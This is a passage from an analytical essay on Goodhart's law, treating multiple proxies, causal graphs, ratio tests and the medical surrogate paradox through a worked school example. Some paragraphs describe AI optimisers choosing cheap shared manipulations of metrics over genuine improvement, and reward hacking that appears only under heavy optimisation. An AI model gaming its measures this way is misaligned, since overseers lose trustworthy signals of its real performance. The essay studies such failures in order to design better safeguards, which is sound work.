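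Manheim concedes that his example probably fails, because the endorphin goal is so wrong that the rats would likely still take up half the universe. He says that neither weighting nor randomisation can fix a bad enough utility function. The result is even worse in the simple arithmetic above, where the system gives the rats everything if they produce twenty times as many endorphins per unit of resources. The example therefore supports the limited claim that a second measure can correct a moderate error in the first if the right action does nearly as well on the faulty measure as the wrong one does.

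### How much a rise in several proxies proves

In the exchange with Demski, Manheim says that the correct causal structure will be "more likely to increase all metrics than most others". This is a claim about evidence, and we can put numbers on it. Let 20% of the policies open to a school work through pupils' understanding and raise every mark. The other 80% affect the marks directly, and each has a 0.3 chance of raising any given mark, independently of the rest. The head teacher tries a policy chosen at random and finds that all k of the marks she records have gone up. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the policy works through understanding is

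0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3^k)

Each additional mark that rises multiplies the odds by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so her probability is 45% if one mark rises and 90% if three do.

Uncertainty helps here in a way it could not with paperclips and staples, because a policy that acts on the common cause of the marks should affect all of them.

The calculation assumes that manipulations work on each mark separately. But some may raise every mark at once, as when someone edits the school's database or gives pupils all the questions in advance. These are shared manipulations. If they make up 5 of the 80 percentage points, the probability becomes

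0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.3^k)

| Marks recorded, all of which rise | No shared manipulations | 5% shared manipulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42% |
| 2 | 74% | 63% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |
| Limit as marks are added | 100% | 80% |

The second column cannot exceed 80%, however many marks are used. In general, if a fraction g of policies work through the goal and a fraction s are shared manipulations, the limit is g / (g + s). A head teacher with fifty marks could rule out almost every policy that raises marks by luck or by separate tricks, but not the 5% of policies that raise all the marks through a shared manipulation.

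It matters more, then, which marks she adds than how many. With three marks she is at 74%. A fourth that the shared manipulations also raise takes her only to 78%. If the fourth mark comes from an outside examiner, so that a shared manipulation has just a 0.3 chance of raising it, the figure is 90%. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends diversification for a similar reason. Different metrics usually demand different behaviour and are partly in tension, which makes them harder to game together. He adds that an extra metric can improve the system even if it correlates less well with the goal than the first one. On the numbers above this is quite plausible, since the outside examiner's mark is useful mainly because the database does not contain it. (Reward models with correlated errors raise the same difficulty in language model training.)

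### What a search finds

These probabilities apply to a policy that the head teacher picks at random. Out of 100 policies, about 27 would raise all three marks: 20 through understanding, 5 through shared manipulation and 2 by luck. If she picks one of the 27 at random, she has a 74% chance of getting one that works through understanding. If she instead looks for the policy that raises the marks most for the money, the proportions no longer matter, because a single shared manipulation can mislead her if it is the cheapest way to raise marks.

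Suppose a head teacher wants exam and homework marks to rise by the same amount, and by as much as her budget allows. Better teaching costs 5 units for each point it adds to understanding, and so to every mark. Coaching costs 2 units for each point it adds to the exam mark, and lenient marking costs 1 unit for each point it adds to the homework mark. Manipulating both marks therefore costs 3 units a point, so a search for the largest rise will select manipulation over teaching.

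If we add an oral test that takes 3 units a point to manipulate, raising all three marks by a point through separate manipulations takes 6 units, and teaching becomes the most efficient way to raise them together. But if someone discovers a single manipulation that raises all three by a point for 4 units, manipulation is again more efficient than teaching. The results below assume a budget of 60 units.

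| Situation | Cheapest manipulation of all marks | Cost of teaching | Rise in every mark | Rise in understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two marks | 3 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Three marks | 6 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Three marks and a shared manipulation | 4 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Marks rise least in the only row where pupils learn anything. A school that compared the three rows by marks alone would conclude that the oral test had made things worse.

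The general condition is that an agent searching for joint improvement will act through the goal only if

c_V < C

where c_V is the cost of raising every proxy by one point through the goal, and C is the lowest total cost of any set of manipulations that together raise every proxy by one point. Without shared manipulations, C is the sum of the separate costs, so each new proxy increases it. With them, C can never exceed the cost of the cheapest manipulation that covers everything. A new proxy then helps only if that manipulation fails to reach it. The rule also has to specify how far each proxy must rise, to exclude token increases like the single staple.

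The condition is stricter for an agent that maximises an average of the proxies, as in Manheim's endorphin example. That agent does not need to raise every mark and can put all its effort into the cheapest. With three equally weighted marks, a unit spent on lenient marking adds 1/3 of a point to the average and a unit spent on teaching adds 1/5. The agent chooses lenient marking, even though manipulating all three marks would cost more than teaching. If mark i costs c_i to manipulate and has weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1, teaching wins only if

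c_V < c_i / w_i for every mark i

Giving more weight to the marks that are harder to manipulate relaxes this condition. The best weights are proportional to the costs, which here means 1/3 for the exam, 1/6 for homework and 1/2 for the oral test. Every c_i / w_i is then 6, the same limit as for joint improvement. But the school has to know the costs to choose these weights. Joint improvement has the advantage that the school can require every mark to rise without knowing them.

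Manheim made a related argument that good enough safeguards in an institution can make cheating take more mental effort than doing what the institution wants. He warned that this does not fully carry over to AI. One reason may be that C depends on who is searching. A pupil might find breaking into the database harder than studying, while a capable AI system might find breaking in trivial. As a system becomes more capable, manipulation and genuine improvement may both get easier, and the condition fails if manipulation does so faster.

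The effort each option takes can also change as the agent optimises harder. If teaching takes 4 units of effort for the first point, 5 for the second and so on, and manipulating all three marks takes 6.5 for every point, the agent teaches for the first three points and manipulates from then on. Such an agent would look well behaved under light optimisation pressure. Reward hacking in language model training follows the same pattern. If the effort rises for manipulation instead, optimising harder moves the agent from manipulation to teaching.

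### Whether the proxies move in the right ratios

So far the head teacher has asked only whether each mark rose. She can learn more from how far they rose. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, show that if an action affects several measurements only through one hidden variable, the measurements must move in fixed ratios. They assume that each measurement depends on the hidden variable in a straight line:

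M_i = λ_i V + e_i

Here λ_i is the sensitivity of measurement i to the hidden variable and e_i is random error. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and so does V. An action that works only through V must then satisfy

(change in M_i) / λ_i = (change in M_j) / λ_j

for every pair of measurements. Both sides equal the change in V, so there is only one value they can take.

The school cannot observe V, but with three marks it can still estimate the sensitivities if the errors are independent of one another. Under that assumption the correlation between two marks is the product of their sensitivities. Let the correlations be 0.40 between exam and homework, 0.48 between exam and oral test, and 0.30 between homework and oral test. The sensitivity of the exam mark is then

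√(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30) = 0.8

and the sensitivities of the other two marks are 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 for homework and 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 for the oral test. The school now tries four policies, each on a randomly chosen group of pupils, and compares the average marks with those of a control group. All changes are in standard deviations.

| Policy | Exam | Homework | Oral test | Changes divided by sensitivity |
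|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Some teaching, much exam coaching | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.20 |
| An equal bonus on every mark | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.67 |
| Marks altered in matching ratios | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

All four policies raise every mark, so a rule that required only joint improvement would accept them all. The ratio test rules out the second and third, so it can catch some shared manipulations, such as giving everybody the same bonus. It cannot distinguish the fourth policy from better teaching, because the two produce identical changes. An agent that knew about the test could also optimise the ratios.

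A policy that fails the test can still be useful. The second policy raises understanding by 0.20 standard deviations and also adds coaching. A school that rejected it would lose that improvement in understanding, though it would be right to distrust the exam result.

The hidden variable is whatever the marks have in common, which may not be the goal. If the exam, the homework and the oral test all depend mainly on pupils' confidence with formal questions, a course that builds confidence will raise all three marks in exactly the proportions expected from a rise in the hidden variable, without improving understanding. Better statistics on the same marks cannot reveal this. In other respects the causal graph is favourable, because side effects on understanding also affect the marks. This need not happen when the proxies cause the goal.

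VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire whose five items seem, on the usual statistical checks, to measure one thing. In data on 12,135 people, the items' relation to death over the next four years did not fit a single hidden variable (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). An earlier analysis of much the same data suggests why. Higher satisfaction on four of the items went with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death, while the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had practically no association with that risk. The researchers think dropping this item might help, but warn that the remaining four could still differ in their relation to some other outcome.

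This result suggests that proxies with a single cause may be hard to find. The scale was built to measure one thing, over 34,000 publications have cited the paper that introduced it, and the correlations among its items did not reveal the problem. Its failure does not show which graph is correct, since the items might have effects of their own or there might be several hidden variables. Passing the test would not have proved that there was only one hidden variable, though VanderWeele and Vansteelandt regard repeated passes with many treatments and outcomes as evidence for it.

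A school with only two marks can use another version of the test, which doesn't need the sensitivities but does need at least three groups to compare. Suppose the groups are policy A, policy B and no new policy. If both policies work only through understanding, and A raises the exam mark by 4 points and the homework mark by 2, B should raise them in the same ratio, perhaps by 6 and 3. If B raises them by 6 and 1, at least one of the policies does not work through understanding alone, but the test doesn't show which.

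A widespread coaching scheme that affects only some marks changes the correlations from which the school would estimate the sensitivities. The school should therefore use data from before the scheme, or from pupils who have not taken part.

### Simulating random causal graphs

Manheim suggested exploring his claim on causal graphs, though he was not sure how. The system would control a random subset of the variables, and someone would choose a metric that correlates with the unobservable goal. He expected this to lead quickly to causal Goodhart in most cases. He also expected the problem to shrink if the system was uncertain which metric counted and the possible metrics included both some direct causes of the goal and some metrics the system could tamper with.

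Nobody seems to have published this simulation. The one in the *AISC team report* compares safe actions with unsafe ones instead. One commenter in a related discussion had simulated random variables in causal graphs and found it unhelpful. The commenter argued that people understand causes to some extent, so they do not pick metrics at random for their correlations. In the commenter's view, people go wrong by reasoning badly about causes or by overlooking a way to intercept the metric.

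One version is small enough to work out by hand. Teaching time causes understanding, and understanding causes three marks. In each trial, the agent has a 1/2 chance of controlling teaching time and a separate 1/2 chance of controlling each mark. It can take one action. Acting on teaching time raises understanding and every mark by 1 point, while acting on a mark raises only that mark, by 2 points. In a second set of trials, the agent also has a 1/2 chance of controlling the database, which lets it raise all three marks by 2 points each without affecting understanding.

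| What the agent maximises | Database available? | Raises understanding | Only manipulates | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | No | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Average of three marks | No | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average, if all three rise | No | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| One mark | Sometimes | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Average of three marks | Sometimes | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| Average, if all three rise | Sometimes | 25% | 50% | 25% |

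In both halves of the table, an agent scored on three marks raises understanding twice as often as an agent scored on one, as Manheim predicted. But averaging does little to stop manipulation, because an agent that cannot affect teaching time manipulates whichever mark it can reach. Requiring all three marks to rise prevents this by making the agent do nothing, unless the agent controls the database. These figures come from one fixed graph with convenient numbers, so they show how the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how often it would work on random graphs.

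A full simulation would also need a starting point. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that optimising a proxy in a random causal graph will probably do no harm at first. If every setting starts random, a change that raises the proxy is as likely to help the other variables as to hurt them. Real organisations have usually made the easy improvements already, so they start near a Pareto optimum, a state in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In the essay's example, a nail factory in this state can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker.

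The starting point matters even more when an agent seeks joint improvement than when it optimises a single proxy. From a random start, the agent would find many actions that raise all the proxies, most of them harmless. At a Pareto optimum for the proxies, no such action exists, so an agent that requires joint improvement does nothing until someone supplies more resources or a new idea. The new idea might be a better way to teach or the first shared manipulation that anyone has noticed.

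## When the proxies cause the goal

Homework marks and exam marks reflect a pupil's understanding, but time spent on homework and in class helps to produce it. If a school records hours instead of marks, the arrows run from the proxies to the goal:

M1 → V ← M2

Here M1 is a pupil's weekly hours of homework, M2 is weekly hours in class and V is still understanding. This situation seems ideal for joint improvement because both proxies cause understanding, so increasing them ought to increase it, though the policy may also affect understanding in ways that the hours do not capture.

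### The linear case

Suppose that each extra hour adds a fixed amount to understanding, whoever the pupil is and however many hours they already do. A policy then has this effect:

change in V = β1 × (change in M1) + β2 × (change in M2) + D

β1 is the effect of an hour of homework with class time held fixed, and β2 is the effect of an hour in class with homework held fixed. D is the side effect, which covers everything the policy does to understanding by routes that pass through neither proxy.

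Suppose the school starts to fine parents for late homework and missed classes. Homework and class time each go up by 2 hours a week, and each extra hour adds 1 point of understanding. The fines also make pupils resent the subject, which lowers understanding by 5 points. The change in V is 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so understanding falls even though both proxies rose and both help pupils understand.

If both effects are positive and both proxies rise, V must rise unless D is negative. In that case, V rises only if the gains through the proxies are larger than the loss. The proxies contain no information about D, because understanding comes after everything the head teacher records.

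She could ask for a larger rise in hours. If the resentment takes away 5 points however large the fines are, a policy that adds 3 hours to each proxy raises understanding by 1 point, and she breaks even at 2.5 hours each. Biostatisticians call this kind of cut-off a surrogate threshold effect. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) explain in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that it is the smallest effect on a proxy that predicts a meaningful effect on the outcome, and that estimating it properly takes several earlier studies. The cut-off doesn't help if the resentment grows with the fines. If it takes away 2.5 points for every hour that the fines add to each proxy, fines large enough to add 4 hours to each change understanding by 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 points. A school that searched for the largest joint rise in hours would choose the heaviest fines and lower understanding the most.

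### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate when it replaces an outcome that is slower or more expensive to measure, as blood pressure does for heart disease. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the name "surrogate paradox" to a case where a treatment raises the surrogate, and raising the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Other statisticians also use the name when the surrogate and the outcome are positively correlated, even if the surrogate doesn't affect the outcome.

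The fines produce the paradox through a side effect, but Chen and colleagues showed that it can also occur with surrogates that meet the standards statisticians had proposed. Under Prentice's standard, once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. Under the principal surrogate standard, the treatment has no effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate it leaves unchanged. With a strong surrogate, the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate, so there is no side effect (D is zero), but the surrogate can still mislead us about the direction of the effect.

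The clearest illustration uses made-up numbers for a drug that corrects an irregular heartbeat. (Real drugs of this type did go wrong, and their trials come up later.) *Novel criteria to exclude the surrogate paradox and their optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) takes the example from Chen and colleagues. The proxy is a normal rhythm and the goal is survival. Patients differ in an unmeasured trait.

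| | Patients without the trait | Patients with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 30% | 70% |
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if rhythm is abnormal | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if rhythm is normal | 98% | 99% |

On average the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm by 62.2 percentage points, because 0.7 × 0.97 − 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.622. A normal rhythm raises the average chance of survival by 30.1 points, because 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.301. Multiplying the two suggests that the drug should save about 19 patients in every hundred. But its actual effect on survival is

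0.7 × 0.97 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.19 × 0.98 = −0.049

so it kills about 5 in a hundred. The drug corrects the rhythm of patients who would nearly all have survived anyway, and disturbs the rhythm of some who cannot survive without a normal one.

Yin and colleagues blame the unmeasured trait, which affects both rhythm and survival. They correctly say that without it, the drug's effect on survival would equal the product of the two averages. But the problem arises because the trait makes the drug work in opposite directions in the two groups. If the drug increased the chance of a normal rhythm by the same amount in both groups, survival would rise, even though the trait would still affect both rhythm and survival.

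### Conditions that rule it out

In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele published a set of conditions that exclude the paradox even for a proxy with side effects. Let A be the action, with higher values meaning more of it, and M the proxy. Let U stand for every common cause of the proxy and the goal, whether or not anyone has measured it. The agent chooses A freely or at random, so nothing in U affects A. VanderWeele's Proposition 3 requires that

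(a) E(V | a, m, u) does not fall as a or m increases, for any u

(b) P(M > m | a, u) does not fall as a increases, for any m and u

If both hold, more of the action never lowers the average of V.

Condition (a) requires that, within each group of people who share the same values of U, a higher proxy never goes with a lower expected goal, and the action does not lower the goal by some other route while the proxy stays the same. Condition (b) requires the action to shift the whole distribution of the proxy upwards in every such group, so a higher average across the population is not enough.

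We can see why the conditions work by imagining that the action happens in two stages. First it changes only the proxy. By (b) the proxy's distribution moves up in every group, and by (a) this cannot lower the goal. Then the action has its remaining effects, which by (a) cannot lower the goal either. Since the goal does not fall in any group, its average across groups cannot fall.

VanderWeele concluded that the paradox can arise in only three ways. The fines are an example of an opposing side effect. For any given number of hours, a pupil who faces fines understands less than one who does not, which breaks condition (a).

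Optimising a proxy can also backfire because of confounding, where something else affects both the proxy and the goal. Suppose half the pupils are highly motivated, do 6 hours of homework a week and score 70 for understanding. The other half do 2 hours and score 50. The school sees 5 more points for every extra hour. But the homework is busywork, and each hour lowers a pupil's score by 1 point because of lost sleep. Motivation explains the whole difference. If the school makes everyone do 4 more hours, it might expect a gain of 20 points, but the scores fall to 66 and 46.

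Adding more proxies of the same kind would not protect against this. Motivated pupils probably also borrow more library books and join more clubs, so a school could raise all these figures without teaching its pupils anything.

Finally, the action may raise the proxy in people who benefit little from the increase. Suppose an hour of homework is worth 4 points to half the pupils and 0.5 points to the rest. A new online system gets the pupils who gain little from homework to do 3 more hours, but it discourages the others, who do 1 hour less. On average, pupils do 1 more hour and an hour is worth 2.25 points, so the school expects a gain of 2.25 points. The actual average change is (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 4) / 2, a loss of 1.25 points. The heart drug fails in the same way, and both cases break condition (b).

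Even when all pupils are alike, a rise in average homework may not be enough to raise the pass rate. Suppose every pupil does 4 hours, and pupils pass if they do at least 3. If a policy leads half the pupils to do 10 hours and half to do none, average homework rises from 4 hours to 5, but the pass rate falls from 100% to 50%. Condition (b) excludes this policy because the share of pupils who do more than 2 hours falls. The condition requires that, for any number of hours, the share of pupils who do more than that does not fall. Statisticians call this relation a stochastic order.

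### Several proxies and how they overlap

The criteria so far concern one proxy on one path. A treatment may affect an outcome through several paths, so Luo, Cai and Geng (2019) derive criteria for a set of surrogates in *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates*.

Measuring another path helps because part of the side effect is then measured. The school could add a questionnaire on how much pupils enjoy the subject. Enjoyment then becomes a third proxy, M3, through which the fines cause their 5-point loss. The school sees homework and class time rise but enjoyment fall, so a rule that requires every proxy to improve rejects the fines. When the proxies cause the goal, a further proxy is useful only if it lies on a path that the existing ones miss.

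Measuring one more path can also make the record look better without reducing the danger. Suppose the side effect of −5 is the sum of a loss of 8 points through resentment and a gain of 3 through friendships that pupils make in class. A school that measures friendships but not resentment now has three proxies, and all three rise. The unmeasured side effect has grown from −5 to −8, and understanding still falls by 1 point. The school can treat D as zero only when the proxies cover every path.

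Covering every path is still not enough if the proxies interact. Let V be 1 for a pupil who understands the topic and 0 for one who doesn't, and suppose understanding takes both the lesson and the homework. At first, half the pupils do both and the other half do neither. The school then relaxes its rules so that most pupils need to do only one. Attendance and homework completion each rise from 50% to 60%, but the share of pupils who do both falls to 20%.

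| Share of pupils who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Do the homework | 50% | 60% |
| Attend the lesson | 50% | 60% |
| Do at least one of these | 50% | 100% |
| Do both | 50% | 20% |

Both averages have risen, but the share of pupils who understand the topic has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. No side effect caused the fall, because V depends only on the two proxies.

The table also shows what Luo and colleagues' approach requires. They compare proxies by stochastic orders of random vectors, which order whole joint distributions instead of separate averages. In the usual version, the share of pupils must not fall in any set of results that contains every improvement on its members. With two yes-or-no proxies there are four such sets to check, one for each row of the table. The relaxed rules pass on three and fail on the fourth.

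Suppose that once we know both proxies, knowing the policy doesn't help us predict a pupil's understanding. Luo and colleagues use a condition of this kind for some of their results. The policy can then change average understanding only by changing how many pupils have each combination of homework and attendance. If better combinations never go with less understanding and the joint distribution has moved up in the sense above, average understanding cannot fall. This holds whether the two proxies have additive effects, substitute for each other or are both essential.

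A guarantee this general requires a lot of data. Three yes-or-no proxies have 18 sets to check, and five have 7,579. A school that knows how its proxies combine needs much less. If lessons and homework simply add to understanding, the two averages are enough. If pupils need both, the school should count the pupils who do both, which is easy if it records lessons and homework for the same pupils.

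When two proxies each average 60%, the overlap can be anything from 20% to 60%, and the relaxed rules produce the worst case of 20%. To be sure from averages alone that at least half the pupils do both, the school would need each average to reach 75%. With k proxies that are all essential, each average must reach 1 − 0.5/k, which is 90% for five proxies and 95% for ten. A small rise in every average is therefore less reassuring when more proxies are essential.

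### Signs on the arrows

An agent often knows the direction of each effect but not its size. VanderWeele and the epidemiologist James Robins worked out when knowing the direction is enough. They mark an arrow from X to Y with a plus if raising X never shifts the distribution of Y downwards, and with a minus if raising X never shifts it upwards, whatever the values of Y's other direct causes. An arrow gets no sign if the effect goes in different directions for different people.

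The sign of a path is the product of the signs along it. If every path from the action to the goal is positive, more of the action cannot lower the average of the goal. For example, suppose a school bans phones in the evening:

- ban → (+) homework → (+) understanding
- ban → (−) time on phones → (−) understanding

Two negative effects in sequence make a positive one, so both paths are positive and the ban cannot do harm on average. The school does not need to know how large any effect is. It also does not need to measure the common causes of homework and understanding, provided that the signs of the effects stay the same whatever values those causes take.

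Now suppose that longer homework also cuts into sleep:

- ban → (+) homework → (−) sleep → (+) understanding

This path is negative, so the school can no longer judge the ban from the signs alone. The ban may still be a good idea, but to find out, the school has to compare how much is gained through homework with how much is lost through sleep.

A positive average effect is not enough to justify a plus on an arrow. In the heart drug example, the arrow from drug to rhythm cannot have a plus, because the drug makes a normal rhythm less likely in patients without the trait. It would be easy to give it one by mistake, since the average effects of drug on rhythm and of rhythm on survival are both positive. The same requirement excludes the relaxed school rules. If the arrows from the policy to attendance and to homework both had a plus, pupils who were already certain to do both would have kept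 doing both, and the overlap could not have dropped below 50%.

Signed graphs tend to become less useful as they become more complete. Suppose an agent draws ten separate paths from its action to the goal, and each independently has a 90% chance of being positive. The chance that all ten are positive is only about 35%. A graph with two paths will give a clear answer more often, but that may be because its author left out paths that would have made the answer unclear.

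### Which conditions data can test

Nobody can check Proposition 3 directly if some of the common causes in U are unmeasured, so Yin and colleagues looked for a condition that uses only quantities an agent could estimate. They consider a proxy and a goal that are both yes-or-no and, at first, an action with no side effect. The agent knows how often the proxy and the goal occur together under the old practice, and how often the proxy occurs under the new action. It also knows γ, the average effect of the proxy on the goal. It has no data on the goal under the new action.

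There are 16 kinds of patient in this setting, because rhythm can respond to the drug in four ways and survival can respond to rhythm in four ways. Yin and colleagues used linear programming to find the mixture of kinds that fits the known figures and makes the action look worst. They found that the action must raise the goal if γ is greater than the smaller of these two numbers:

P(M = 0 | A = 1) + P(V = 1, M = 1 | A = 0)

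2 × P(V = 1, M = 1 | A = 0) + P(V = 0, M = 0 | A = 0)

We can apply this test to the heart drug. With the drug, 7.0% of patients have an abnormal rhythm. Without it, 30.2% have a normal rhythm and survive, and 2.0% have an abnormal rhythm and die. The two numbers in the test are 0.372 and 0.624, so γ must be above 0.372 for the drug to pass. It is 0.301, so the test correctly does not clear the drug. Someone who checked only whether γ was positive would have approved it.

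A harmless action can also fail the test. Yin and colleagues call their criterion "almost necessary", meaning that whenever it fails, some set of hidden facts would produce both the same data and the paradox, though the data cannot show whether those facts are the real ones. The agent also needs to obtain γ, and it cannot use a correlation between proxy and goal if they have common causes. In the basic version, the agent must assume that its action has no side effects, but Yin and colleagues extend the criterion to actions that have them.

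Another set of conditions needs no knowledge of common causes at all. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) uses a version of it. In a randomised trial that records both the proxy and the goal, statisticians can check three things:

- people with a higher proxy do at least as well on the goal, on average
- the treatment shifts the distribution of the proxy upwards
- among people with the same value of the proxy, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not

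The busywork example fails on the last point. Pupils who do 6 hours a week score 70 under the old rules and 46 under the new policy, because unmotivated pupils now do the hours that only motivated ones used to do. Comparing the two scores reveals the confounding even though nobody has measured motivation.

Hsiao and colleagues describe formal statistical tests of conditions like these and raise two difficulties. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so it is unclear what to conclude when one fails. More seriously, anyone who can run the tests has already measured the goal and can see directly whether the treatment helped. The agent needs to judge a new action for which it has only the proxies. If it relies on an old trial, it must assume that the relation between proxy and goal has stayed the same, and *Efficient Testing* describes its own assumptions about carrying information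 between studies as strong and untestable.

Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much that relation would have to change before the treatment did harm. They start from the relation in the old study and generate many others within some distance of it. Each one, combined with the proxy values from the new study, implies an effect on the goal. They call the share of these effects that are negative the "resilience probability", which is slightly confusing because a higher value means that more of the relations imply harm. If even small changes to the old relation often give a negative effect, a rise in the proxy should not be reassuring.

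With only one old study, the researcher has to decide how far the relation between proxy and goal might change. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate this from several completed studies. They fit smooth curves for the average relation, one for treated people and one for untreated people, and measure how far individual studies depart from them. They then simulate perhaps 500 versions of the new study and count how many show harm.

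A much simpler calculation shows what this adds to a yes-or-no test. Suppose past policies imply a gain of 3 points from a given rise in homework, but actual results have varied around such predictions with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation is normally distributed, the policy has about a 7% chance of doing harm, compared with 31% for a predicted gain of 1 point. To keep the chance of harm below 5%, the school should accept only policies with a predicted gain of at least 3.3 points.

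This calculation assumes that the new policy is drawn from the same pool as the old ones, and Hsiao and Parast's model makes a similar assumption. That may be reasonable for the next drug in a familiar class, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that searches through unusual actions for whatever raises its proxies most, because an action chosen this way is unlike the earlier cases.

When there are thousands of candidate proxies, someone also has to choose among them. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, propose a way to do this and apply it to gene activity as a proxy for the antibody response to flu vaccines. For each trial, they estimate the probability that a randomly chosen treated person has a higher value of the goal than a randomly chosen untreated person, counting ties as half. They then subtract the same probability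 calculated for the proxy. If the difference is near zero, the treatment seems to move both by about the same amount. They average the differences across trials, keep the proxies whose average is reliably close to zero, and combine these into a weighted score.

A proxy can pass this test and still allow the paradox in a particular trial. Suppose ten trials give an average difference of 0, with a standard error of 0.028, while the true difference varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.08. The proxy easily passes with a tolerance of 0.1, but the 95% range for a new trial is about −0.19 to 0.19. If treated people beat untreated people on the proxy 60% of the time, the corresponding figure for the goal could be as low as 41%, which would mean the treatment does harm. Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting the prediction interval, which is this wider range, for such reasons. They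 also advise using different data to select the proxies and to build the combined score, since a proxy that looks good by luck will look good again in the same data.

However large a randomised trial is, no one can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Suppose 50% of pupils pass under the old policy and 60% under the new one. The trial data would look the same if everyone who would have passed before still passes, or if 40% of pupils would have passed before but now fail and 50% would have failed before but now pass.

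*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points, so there is no paradox in Chen and colleagues' sense. Yet it worsens the outcome for 23.5% of people through a side effect. Their medical example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes serious bleeding in some patients. An agent whose goal is an average can ignore this harm, but one that should not leave any individual worse off has to account for it, and it cannot identify those individuals from the proxies' separate averages or their joint distribution.

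Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, respond by planning for the worst case. They look for a transformation of the proxies, such as a weighted score, that changes in each person by about as much as that person's outcome does. They consider a range of possible relationships between the same person's results with and without treatment, and choose the score that performs best under the least favourable one. Giving every proxy a weight of zero is always an option and yields a performance of zero, so their method does this if no score performs better than zero in the worst case.

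Taking the worst case resembles maximising the minimum over hypotheses, but it leads to a different policy from raising all the proxies together. When Liu and colleagues' method cannot rule out that a proxy points the wrong way, it relies on that proxy less, whereas a rule of joint improvement would still require the proxy to rise. In their simulations, this reduced reliance makes predictions less accurate when the proxies are sound. The method also assumes that people with the same background characteristics respond in the same way in the old and new populations, and like the other methods it starts from a trial that measured the goal.

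## Noise, extreme values and omitted goods

Suppose the head teacher learns that understanding causes all her marks, and that none of the policies she is considering manipulates a mark. Then the causal form of Goodhart's law is no longer a threat, but luck, a few very large errors, or a good that she values but does not measure can still mislead her. Combining several marks reduces the effect of ordinary luck, but it may do little about very large errors and nothing about a good that no mark reflects.

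### Averaging out luck

Let V be the change in understanding that a policy produces, with an average of zero across the policies on offer. The school tries each policy on a group of pupils and records k marks:

M_i = V + e_i

V and the errors follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and the errors are independent of V. They may not be independent of one another. If the trial class was already improving for some other reason, all its marks will be too high together. Let r be the correlation between any two errors. The average of the k errors then has a variance of

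[k + k(k − 1)r] / k² = r + (1 − r)/k

The best estimate of V is the average mark multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from V. For each point of the average mark, the school should therefore expect this much real change:

1 / (1 + r + (1 − r)/k)

In the last column of the table, the school tries 100 policies and adopts the one with the highest average. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

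| What the school records | Error correlation | Expected V per point of the average | Expected V of the best-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | none | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| Four marks | 0 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Four marks | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited marks | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.05 |
| V itself | none | 1.00 | 2.51 |

When errors correlate at 0.5, four marks carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and no number of marks carries more than two would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low" for sources with jointly normal errors.

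If the school has measured all the policies equally well, shrinkage does not change which one it should choose, because multiplying every score by 0.5 keeps them in the same order. The order can change if some scores are more reliable than others. A policy that scores 2.0 on one mark has an expected effect of 1.0, while a policy that averages 1.5 on four independent marks has an expected effect of 1.2. Shrinkage also matters when policies have drawbacks. If each policy's drawbacks are equivalent to losing 1.1 points of understanding, only the second is worth adopting.

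Under these assumptions, the school gains nothing by also requiring every mark to rise. The average already contains all the information that the marks give about V, so marks of 1 and 1 imply the same expected V as marks of 3 and −1. The extra requirement would also reject good policies. A policy that improves understanding by one standard deviation has an 84% chance of raising any one mark, but with four independent errors it has only a 50% chance of raising all four. Agreement between the marks was useful earlier because it helped to distinguish teaching from manipulation, but here the head teacher already knows that there is no manipulation.

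### When the highest scores are errors

When errors are normal, selecting from more policies also always helps. A school that picks the best of 1,000 policies by a single mark can expect an effect of 2.29, slightly more than if it picked the best of 100 by four independent marks. This conclusion depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

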